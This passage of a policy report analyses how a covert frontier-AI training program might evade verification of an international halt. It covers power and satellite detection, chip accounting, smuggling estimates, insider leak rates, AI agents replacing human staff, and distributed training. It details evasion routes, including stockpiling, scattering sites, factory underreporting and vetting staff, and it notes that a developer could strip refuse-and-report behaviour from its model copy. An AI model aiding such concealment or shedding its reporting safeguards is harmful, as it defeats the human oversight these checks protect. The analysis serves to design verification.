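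With deliberate concealment, larger sites can escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider a site at the top of that range difficult to hide. They stress that this range is uncertain because researchers have studied concealment very little. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, sites in this range would draw 12 to 120 megawatts.

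### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

China was the world's largest Bitcoin mining country until the government banned mining in 2021, and large-scale mining continued illegally after the ban. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. Like AI training, mining uses a lot of electricity around the clock.

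China's recorded share of world Bitcoin mining fell to zero after the 2021 ban, according to *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* put the share at 21 percent for September 2021 to January 2022. At the end of October 2025 it was 14 percent, the third largest in the world.

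Bitcoin News puts the output behind that 14 percent at 145 exahashes, or 145 million trillion guesses, per second. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, the machines would have drawn about 2.9 gigawatts. Older machines that needed 30 joules would have drawn 4.4 gigawatts. Even the lower estimate is more than twice the IT power of Colossus 2 and equals the draw of about 2.4 million H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each. The ban therefore appears to have left room for a far larger illegal operation than any of the clusters considered above.

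Outsiders could still estimate the total amount of mining, but they could not locate every mine. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards, and the pools can see roughly where their members connect from. Cambridge worked with several pools to produce its figures, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban*. Equipment sales were another sign. China's share of revenue at Canaan, a maker of mining machines, rose from 2.8 percent in 2022 to 30.3 percent in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. A covert AI cluster would not need to join a pool, so observers would lose pool data, the best of these sources.

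Mining is also easier to scatter. Each machine can work almost independently, so miners could spread 2.9 gigawatts over thousands of small sites, whereas AI developers normally keep their chips close together. A later part discusses whether AI developers could scatter their chips too.

The comparison is weaker still if officials tolerated the mining. HackerNoon's *China regains 14 percent of global bitcoin mining share in surprise revival* interprets weak enforcement and shifting policy signals as possible signs of tolerance. The evidence is thin, but local officials had a clear motive, since mines buy their provinces' surplus electricity. If those officials chose not to look, the miners' survival is little evidence of how a covert program would fare against determined inspectors.

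A company hiding from its own government could not count on such tolerance, but a state program could, because local officials would be protecting it and only foreigners or informers would have a reason to expose it. The mining case suggests that domestic electricity records are little use for detecting such a program if the people who hold them do not want to act.

### Hiding among ordinary industrial sites

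Even without help from officials, a covert developer could try to blend in with lawful users of electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers of more than 10 megawatts worldwide, and note that over 80 percent of data-center power goes to uses other than AI. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. The United States also has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips, so they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

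Defenders of physical detection reply that images and records only need to be good enough to guide inspectors to a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images to identify suspicious sites, then inspecting them. Records from companies that supply data-center equipment could help identify more sites. Inside a building, inspectors can look for chips and check for hidden rooms.

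Electricity records can also reveal a factory that makes too little product for the power it uses. An aluminum smelter needs roughly 14 megawatt-hours per metric ton. If its owner diverted 60 megawatts to 50,000 H100s for a year, output would fall by about 37,500 tons, and customers, tax authorities or inspectors might notice. An existing data center would hide the training better because it has no physical product to compare with its power use.

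Grid records won't reveal a site that generates its own power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 1,300 megawatts of generation for Colossus 2 and no grid power. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest proposed AI campuses also plan to generate power off the grid. But aerial photographs can still reveal the generators. Photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where the owner had been offered permits for only 15.

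A government can order its own utilities to hand over their records, but would need an agreement or spies to obtain a rival's. Military sites are even harder to inspect, because the host may have lawful reasons to keep inspectors out.

Inspectors are more likely to find a covert cluster if they can first narrow the list of possible sites. Suppose 500 sites in a country could house the cluster and a treaty allows 18 inspections a year, the New START quota. If inspectors choose sites at random each year, they have a 17 percent chance of visiting the covert site within five years. If images and electricity records cut the list to 50 sites, including the covert one, the chance rises to 89 percent. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, satellites could help narrow the list in this way for 10-megawatt sites but probably not for 1-megawatt sites.

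## Chip purchases and the gaps in the records

A covert developer can put its program in an ordinary building, but it still has to get the chips from a supplier. Many researchers would therefore rather count chips than search for buildings. Hidden data centers are hard to find, and Scher and Thiergart point out that advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. Chips are also more specific to AI than power or cooling equipment, and they all come through a narrow supply chain.

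The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center and, if tracking failed, halt production.

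### How the accounting works

Inspectors would start with the number of chips produced, then subtract the chips they had located and an estimate of those that had broken or been scrapped, leaving an unexplained remainder. Nuclear inspectors do the same with plutonium and uranium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

A covert program can hide in this remainder if the figures are uncertain enough. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing missing chips and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be at least about 3.3 times the standard error of the remainder. In a world stock of 20 million H100e, they could notice 100,000 missing H100e only if the standard error was at most about 30,000, or 0.15 percent of the stock. To notice 10,000, they would need a standard error of at most about 0.015 percent.

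Such accuracy is more plausible for chips than for plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, while factories process plutonium as powders and liquids. No complete register of the world's AI chips exists today, but with one, inspectors could identify each chip that was unaccounted for and start with its last recorded owner.

Losses would add some uncertainty even then. If 1 to 3 percent of 20 million H100e failed each year, the expected annual loss would be 200,000 to 600,000 H100e. Those rates are invented, but outsiders do have to guess how many chips have gone out of use. Epoch AI, for instance, assumed that the cloud company CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older chips during 2023. Requiring owners to hand over broken chips would remove most of this problem.

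### What the public figures show

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that companies had sold frontier AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s (H100e) by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is different. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million H100e to an owner, which matches its combined estimates for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI and CoreWeave. The table shows where the rest went.

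| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large American companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers, through legal channels | 1.12 million | 6% |
| All other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

Even the total number of chips sold is an estimate, because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales, as *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains. It estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales by dividing revenue by estimated prices, and sales of Google's own chips, called TPUs, from the earnings statements of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for Google's TPUs. The difference of 1.4 million H100e is enough for fourteen clusters of 100,000 H100e each. However, Google knows how many TPUs it bought, so an auditor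 with access to its books could get an actual count.

The figures are also a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If the stock grew 2.6-fold again and the share not traced to the seven companies stayed the same, the untraced amount would rise from 4.5 million to nearly 12 million H100e in a year. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so the same percentage error becomes more serious as the stock grows.

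### Why an unknown location is not a hidden program

Far fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips in identified facilities at 15 percent, the figure Epoch AI reported in November 2025. By the end of March 2026, the share had risen to 26 percent, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e (Cottier, 2026, *Largest AI Data Center*), on its way to 46 percent in December. It rose because Epoch AI studied more sites, not because anyone uncovered a wave of secret data centers. Many of the chips Epoch AI has still not located are probably in ordinary data centers it has not examined.

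Some chips can't be matched to a data center because they haven't been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 but only about 16 million were running, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and use. The other 4 million were in transit, in server factories or waiting for a building. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures don't include.

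Most of the 3.36 million H100e in the last row of the table also have unremarkable owners. Epoch AI thinks the most important group is neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. There are at least dozens of them. Other owners include national laboratories, projects backed by governments outside the United States, and businesses that want their own hardware, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025.

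Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million outside the seven companies, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, because one developer would have to control nearly all the missing chips to reach that size. But the bound isn't strict, since a named company could also move some of its chips to an undeclared site. The ownership figures show who bought the chips, but not where they are or who rents them.

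### What smuggling to China reveals

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing from the records when governments are already trying to control where chips go. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

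Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. It first added up cases of diversion, the movement of chips out of the legal supply chain, from indictments and news investigations, and reached a total of about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up most of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, so the accounting method, applied to this one company, leaves a gap of about 50,000.

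The researchers then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered cases. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion had been detected, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Without the other adjustments, 282,000 H100e would imply a total of 2.8 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and about 350,000 at 80 percent. The full calculation gave a median of 530,000.

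The second estimate started with the sellers in China. Based on news reports, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who import chips without going through a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the set based on diversion, and acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval. Some of the same cases inform both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

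Trade statistics can also show signs of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

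Earlier estimates show how slowly the evidence on chip smuggling has improved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) simulated smuggling before there was much evidence of it on a large scale. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate the total for 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used that result to project the volume for 2025.

| Estimate | Period covered | Median | Range |
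|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | One year of a concerted effort | None given | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The last three estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, and Epoch AI modeled its resale estimate on CNAS's. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ mainly over which chips the smugglers bought. Epoch AI counted only about 20 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more computing power, because it assumed more of them were Nvidia's newer models. Customs forms and invoices that give only the number of chips therefore leave much uncertainty about how much computing power was smuggled.

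A single covert program would probably have fewer than 660,000 H100e, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers. Epoch AI notes that reselling them is not illegal in China, which helps explain why dealers advertised and reporters could find those dealers. Such an open market could hardly survive a halt that China also enforced. The remaining trade would be smaller but harder for journalists to observe.

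Large purchases also carry more risk because they may require several shipments, any of which could be exposed. If a program needs ten shipments, each with an independent 25 percent chance of exposure, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is only about 6 percent. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI's 25 percent is the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light, not the chance that a given shipment is exposed. Epoch AI also points out that catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. Public exposure can still come late. American officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspected front company long before the indictment made the case public.

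### What would shrink the remainder

Access to company records would help most with chips already sold. CoreWeave's required disclosures to investors show how well different records can be checked against one another. The company reported adding 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI calculated 1,454 watts from the server specifications, about 1 percent less. If CoreWeave had omitted a tenth of the chips from its count but still included their power, the result would have been over 1,600 watts per chip.

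Auditors could also compare chips with their parts. Every AI chip of this kind needs a processor, stacks of memory and space on a packaging line, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to compare demand for each part with its supply. Outsiders find this difficult. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated from packaging orders that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, but You and colleagues later put the number at about 2 million. Inspectors inside the packaging plants could count the chips directly, but they would still have to check that chips recorded as defective had been destroyed.

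For declared data centers, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Governments could start doing this immediately. Inspectors would only need to check a sample of the chips. If 1 percent of the chips at a site were missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A single visit is not enough, however. In one of the smuggling cases listed by Epoch AI, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site.

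Chips could also report their own locations. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from another device. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably need better protection against tampering first. The method gives only a general location, which makes it easier for governments to accept, but the owner could move a chip to another building in the same city without anyone noticing.

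Financial investigators could look for the payments. MIRI's draft implies a price of about $31,000 per H100e, so 50,000 H100e would cost about $1.6 billion. A company with no data center would have difficulty explaining payments of that size, and prosecutors say the front company in the Supermicro case could neither store nor use most of what it ordered. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "know your customer" system, in which sellers and cloud companies verify their customers' identities. These tools work best against private buyers and states that import chips. A government that pays its own factories from a secret budget makes no suspicious payments that foreign banks could report.

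Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, three include inspections of chip factories, and only two include financial intelligence. Factory inspections would limit a covert program to chips made before the halt if inspectors could follow all new chips from the production line. The program's hidden stock would then shrink as chips failed.

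### What would enlarge it

A government that expected a halt could lawfully buy chips and store them while the agreement was being negotiated. Stored chips use no power, so the methods for finding data centers would not reveal them. Companies seldom keep large stocks for long because idle chips are expensive. Epoch AI assumes that by late 2025 CoreWeave was buying chips only about five weeks before it could switch them on. A buyer that took delivery of far more chips than it could install would therefore stand out, provided somebody had kept the delivery records. An agreement could require sellers to hand over records from the years before it was signed, when neither buyer nor seller had much reason to falsify them. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that governments need to start early.

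Undeclared production is a more lasting problem, mainly in China. The US Commerce Department estimates that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the number at about 800,000. You et al. suspect that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also used processors from TSMC and imported memory. Their own estimate is 530,000 H100 equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

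Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to be feasible today. It may become feasible if less advanced chips are enough for dangerous training, but they expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data centers it supplies. A declared factory that underreports its output is a more immediate concern. If Huawei's factories had left a tenth of their 2025 production off the books, a covert program would have received about 53,000 H100e in a year without any foreign supplier, smuggler or customs record. Inspectors would have to detect this inside the factory by comparing its output with the silicon and memory it had used.

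## Staff, leaks and informers

An employee can describe a covert program, whereas satellite images and gaps in chip records are only indirect evidence of one. Each employee therefore adds to the risk of discovery, by an amount that depends on what they know and whether they can safely reach an outsider.

### How many people a program needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the employees who might know about an undeclared AI cluster. They include researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered the project, construction and maintenance crews, guards, suppliers of chips and power equipment, and finance and legal staff.

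Published contributor lists and known construction sites give a rough idea of how many people a covert program would involve. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors, and left out the Microsoft staff who ran the hardware. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Some of these people worked on product features that a covert program could skip. The Stargate campus in Abilene, planned for 1.2 gigawatts, had about 2.5 workers on site per megawatt.

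In the table, the small program's research team is the size of GPT-4's core group, and the large program's is the size of GPT-4's full list. The numbers of builders are based on Abilene's ratio, and the other rows are guesses.

| Staff | 10,000 H100e (12 MW) | 100,000 H100e (120 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 85 | 290 |
| Builders and electricians | 30 | 300 |
| Operators and maintenance crews | 20 | 100 |
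| Guards | 10 | 50 |
| Buyers, suppliers and finance staff | 20 | 60 |
| Managers and officials | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 175 | 830 |

By these figures, a program with ten times as many chips needs less than five times as many people, so the risk from insiders grows more slowly than the number of chips. Only the researchers, managers and officials (95 people in the small program and 320 in the large one) would have to know what they were training. The rest might believe that they worked at an ordinary military data center.

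Hiding a program from satellites can increase the number of people involved. A developer could put its chips under water, for example, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that few companies know how to build such a site, and their employees could inform on the program too. Building underground would also take more workers.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each insider has the same chance *p* of exposing the program in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*. For *N* people to keep it for *T* years, this has to happen *N·T* times, so the chance of no leak is (1 − *p*)^(*N·T*). When *p* is small, insiders add about *p·N* to the yearly detection hazard.

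The large program would need 4,150 person-years without a leak to stay secret for five years. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, its chance of managing this is 0.999 to the power of 4,150, or less than 2 percent. The small program would need only 875 person-years, which gives it a 42 percent chance.

Choosing *p* is difficult. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated it from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance program; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. For each case, he took the size of the institution's staff and the number of years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. This gave a yearly rate per person of about 1 in 244,000 for PRISM (30,000 people, six years) and 1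 in 4,080 for the FBI case (500 people, six years).

| Yearly chance that one insider exposes the program | Small program stays secret for five years | Large program stays secret for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 244,000 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 99.6% | 98% |
| 1 in 4,080 (his highest) | 81% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the example above) | 42% | 2% |

Grimes used the lowest rate because he wanted to show that even discreet people could not keep very large secrets. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure. At his highest rate, only about 42 could. A commenter on the journal's website, mjrobbins, objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases whose rates differ more than fiftyfold. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That is true, but with estimates this far apart, the large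 program's chance of staying secret could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises two further objections to Grimes's estimate. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the true leak rate may be lower. But he also counted everyone at an institution as an insider. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the rate per insider was 100 times his estimate. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing he exposed. But they had inside access, so a covert developer would have to worry about colleagues who come across the program as well as those who work on it.

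The study also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that under Grimes's formula, the probability that a secret had already come out could fall over time if the group keeping it shrank. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction* and noted that his main results still held because they assumed groups of constant size.

### Why people do not leak independently

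*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the model, describes leaks as independent events in a "memoryless" process, in which past silence has no effect on the chance of a leak tomorrow. But people on a secret project share an employer, a security service and often a cause, so if one of them is loyal or afraid, the others probably are too.

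Suppose everyone in the large program has the same leak rate, which is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of five years without a leak is then the average of 96 and 2 percent, or 49 percent. If each person independently had the average of the two rates, the chance would be only 12 percent. Shared loyalty therefore makes a large program safer than the simple model suggests. Shared disillusionment makes it less safe, because a scandal or a change of government could turn many employees into potential informers at once.

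Outsiders also have to believe a leak before it exposes a program. Hagen points out that confessions and rumors often fail to get a suspected conspiracy accepted as fact. If outsiders believed only one leak in ten, the large program's chance of surviving five years at a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 2 to 66 percent.

### What happened to earlier secret programs

The table compares four secret weapons projects, whose secrecy ended in different ways. For the two Iranian sites, it gives the number of centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) each had room for, because reliable staff numbers are not public.

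| Program | Size | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 30,000 to 60,000 staff | About 16 years, until 1989 | The defection of an institute director |
| Natanz, Iran | About 50,000 centrifuges | About two years, until 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | About 3,000 centrifuges | About three years, until 2009 | American, British and French intelligence |
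| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 staff at its peak | Three years from the public, until 1945, but not from the Soviet Union | Soviet spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima |

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program in 1973, a year after it signed the treaty banning such weapons. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, 30,000 people would have had a 14 percent chance of keeping the secret for 16 years, and 60,000 people would have had a 2 percent chance. The Soviet state may have been lucky, but it also had advantages that the American institutions Grimes studied lacked. Many of its laboratories passed as civilian drug and vaccine research centers, most employees knew only their own tasks, and few could travel abroad.

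Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program, but they learned its scale only after insiders defected. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected during a trip to Paris and revealed how large the program was. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the organization that ran much of the program, reached the United States in 1992 and added more detail.

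Iran was also an authoritarian state, but its sites stayed secret for a much shorter time. The opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002, while it was still under construction. Fordow was smaller and inside a mountain, yet American officials said after its exposure that they had followed it for several years. Neither site had enriched any uranium before it became public. Foreign intelligence services were already watching Iran closely, as they would probably watch any country with the means to break an AI halt.

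The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from most of its workers, but Army security officers still investigated some 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorized people. The public did not find out, which supports Hagen's point that a leak does not always expose a secret. But at least four people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The laboratory had about 2,500 workers by the end of the war, so the rate over roughly two years was about 1 in 1,000 a year, four times Grimes's highest estimate.

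The Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project mostly acted out of political sympathy, and a covert AI program might have fewer such people or more of them. But under a halt, it matters most whether a program can stay hidden from the rival government, and the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secret from the Soviet government. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because the table would not include a secret program that nobody found or one that collapsed after a month.

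### Rewards, interviews and missing experts

Governments could try to raise the leak rate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes formal whistleblower programs with anonymous reporting, financial rewards and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the fines they help it collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards could encourage false accusations, so under the proposal informers would receive them only when investigators can confirm the report by other means. If rewards doubled the leak rate from 1 in 4,080 to 1 in 2,040, the large program's chance of lasting five years would fall from 36 to 13 percent.

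Informers also need a safe way to talk. Encrypted messages are little help to someone whose computer the employer controls or whose desk is on camera. The proposal would therefore require companies to regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors secure. Every visit would be the same length so that an informer's would not stand out. Inspectors could show employees what the company had declared about their work and ask whether it was true. An employee could then expose a lie without knowing that a violation had taken place.

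Scher and colleagues also propose that the United States and China interview people who used to do research that the halt forbids or who now work in neighboring fields. The researcher's home country could send an observer. Inspectors would monitor where such people work and place auditors in high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies.

Experts who disappear from public view can reveal a program before anyone informs on it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

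The small program's 85 researchers would be 1.7 percent of the 5,000 and 0.12 percent of the 70,000. Many researchers also disappear for innocent reasons. If 5 percent of the 5,000 left the field each year, inspectors would have 250 departures to explain. A halt would put many more out of work. Scher and colleagues point to a center founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar scheme would make AI researchers easier to track and give them less reason to join a covert program.

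Interviews could narrow the list, but lies are hard to detect. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose inspectors used it on 5,000 researchers, 85 of whom were lying about their work for a covert program. If it were 98 percent accurate for both groups, it would flag 83 liars and 98 honest people; at 80 percent, it would flag 68 liars and 983 honest people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

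### Informers in authoritarian states

These schemes depend on cooperation from the country under suspicion, and an authoritarian government can sabotage them while appearing to cooperate. It can coach employees, threaten their families or staff the program with people it has vetted and keeps under watch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that whistleblower incentives might not overcome a major effort to limit what each employee knows and keep staff loyal. A covert program's staff would also be missing from the list of employees inspectors plan to visit. Inspectors could look for missing names by checking publication records and social media, but a government could recruit students who had never published.

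New technology also makes secret contact with informers harder. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, expects AI to search camera footage, travel records and intercepted conversations for signs of espionage, work that used to take large teams of people. He thinks old methods such as dead drops, in which an informer leaves material at an agreed place, will still work if those involved make very few mistakes. A covert program would face more journalists, courts and protected whistleblowers in an open society than in a closed one. If an agreement relied mainly on voluntary informers, China could therefore be more confident of US compliance than the United States could be of Chinese compliance.

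But the Soviet and Iranian cases show that authoritarian control does not stop every leak, and Pasechnik needed only one trip abroad to defect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which can gather information without the suspect country's permission. Potential informers in AI may also have a motive that few weapons scientists had. Mulligan observes that many people in AI have mixed feelings about their work, and that some see national rivalry as trivial compared with the risk to human existence. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for an international effort to make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. A covert program would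 try not to hire such people, but its recruits might come to share their fears as the work advanced.

### AI agents as substitutes for staff

A developer could avoid much of this risk by replacing researchers with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. IFP reports that the time people need for the software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's models outperform people with the same time budget at speeding up AI training. On an open problem in AI safety, the models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. Using a simple forecast, the research organization METR projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

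AI agents could make a covert program much easier to keep secret because they would replace the people who know most. If they did the work of nine in ten researchers, the small program's total staff would fall from 175 to about 99, and the number who had to know what it was training would fall from 95 to about 19. If only those people could expose the program, each at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, its chance of lasting five years would rise from 62 to 91 percent. For the large program, the number who had to know would fall from 320 to 59, and the chance of lasting five years would rise from 20 to 74 percent. It would also become less useful to track experts, since nine missing researchers are much harder to notice than 85.

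AI agents would use some of the scarce chips that a covert developer needs for training. Using them through a company's monitored service could expose the project, so the developer would need its own copy of a capable model. People would still have to give the orders, install and repair the equipment, and guard the site. Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets, but argues that some information, such as a leader's intentions, will still be available only from people.

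*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring developers to train AI models used as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A covert developer could remove that behavior from its own copy, but the people who removed it could also inform on the program.

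## Whether spreading training over many small sites removes the limit

The estimates so far mostly assume that a covert program keeps its chips together. If a developer divided them among hundreds of small sites, each site might use too little power and employ too few people to attract attention. Developers have already trained mid-sized models this way, using what is called distributed training. Whether it removes the size limit depends on how much computing power the developer loses by splitting the chips up, and on how the risks of detection at the separate sites combine.

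### Why chips normally stay together

In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch of text, and each group calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then exchange and average their results, update the weights and start the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, needed about 235,000 such updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

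DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others only the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes and continue from the same updated model. In the original experiments, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also send just the largest changes, in rounded form, and save the rest for a later exchange.

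*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo from Google DeepMind in which sites do not have to wait for one another. In a simulation with eight data centers, it cut the required connection speed from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on a set of tests, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

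### The largest runs so far

The largest completed training run over the ordinary internet is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging results, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have enjoyed the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

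Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 1,000 times as much, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* Under MIRI's draft treaty, a run the size of Covenant-72B's would need approval but would not be banned, because the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP.

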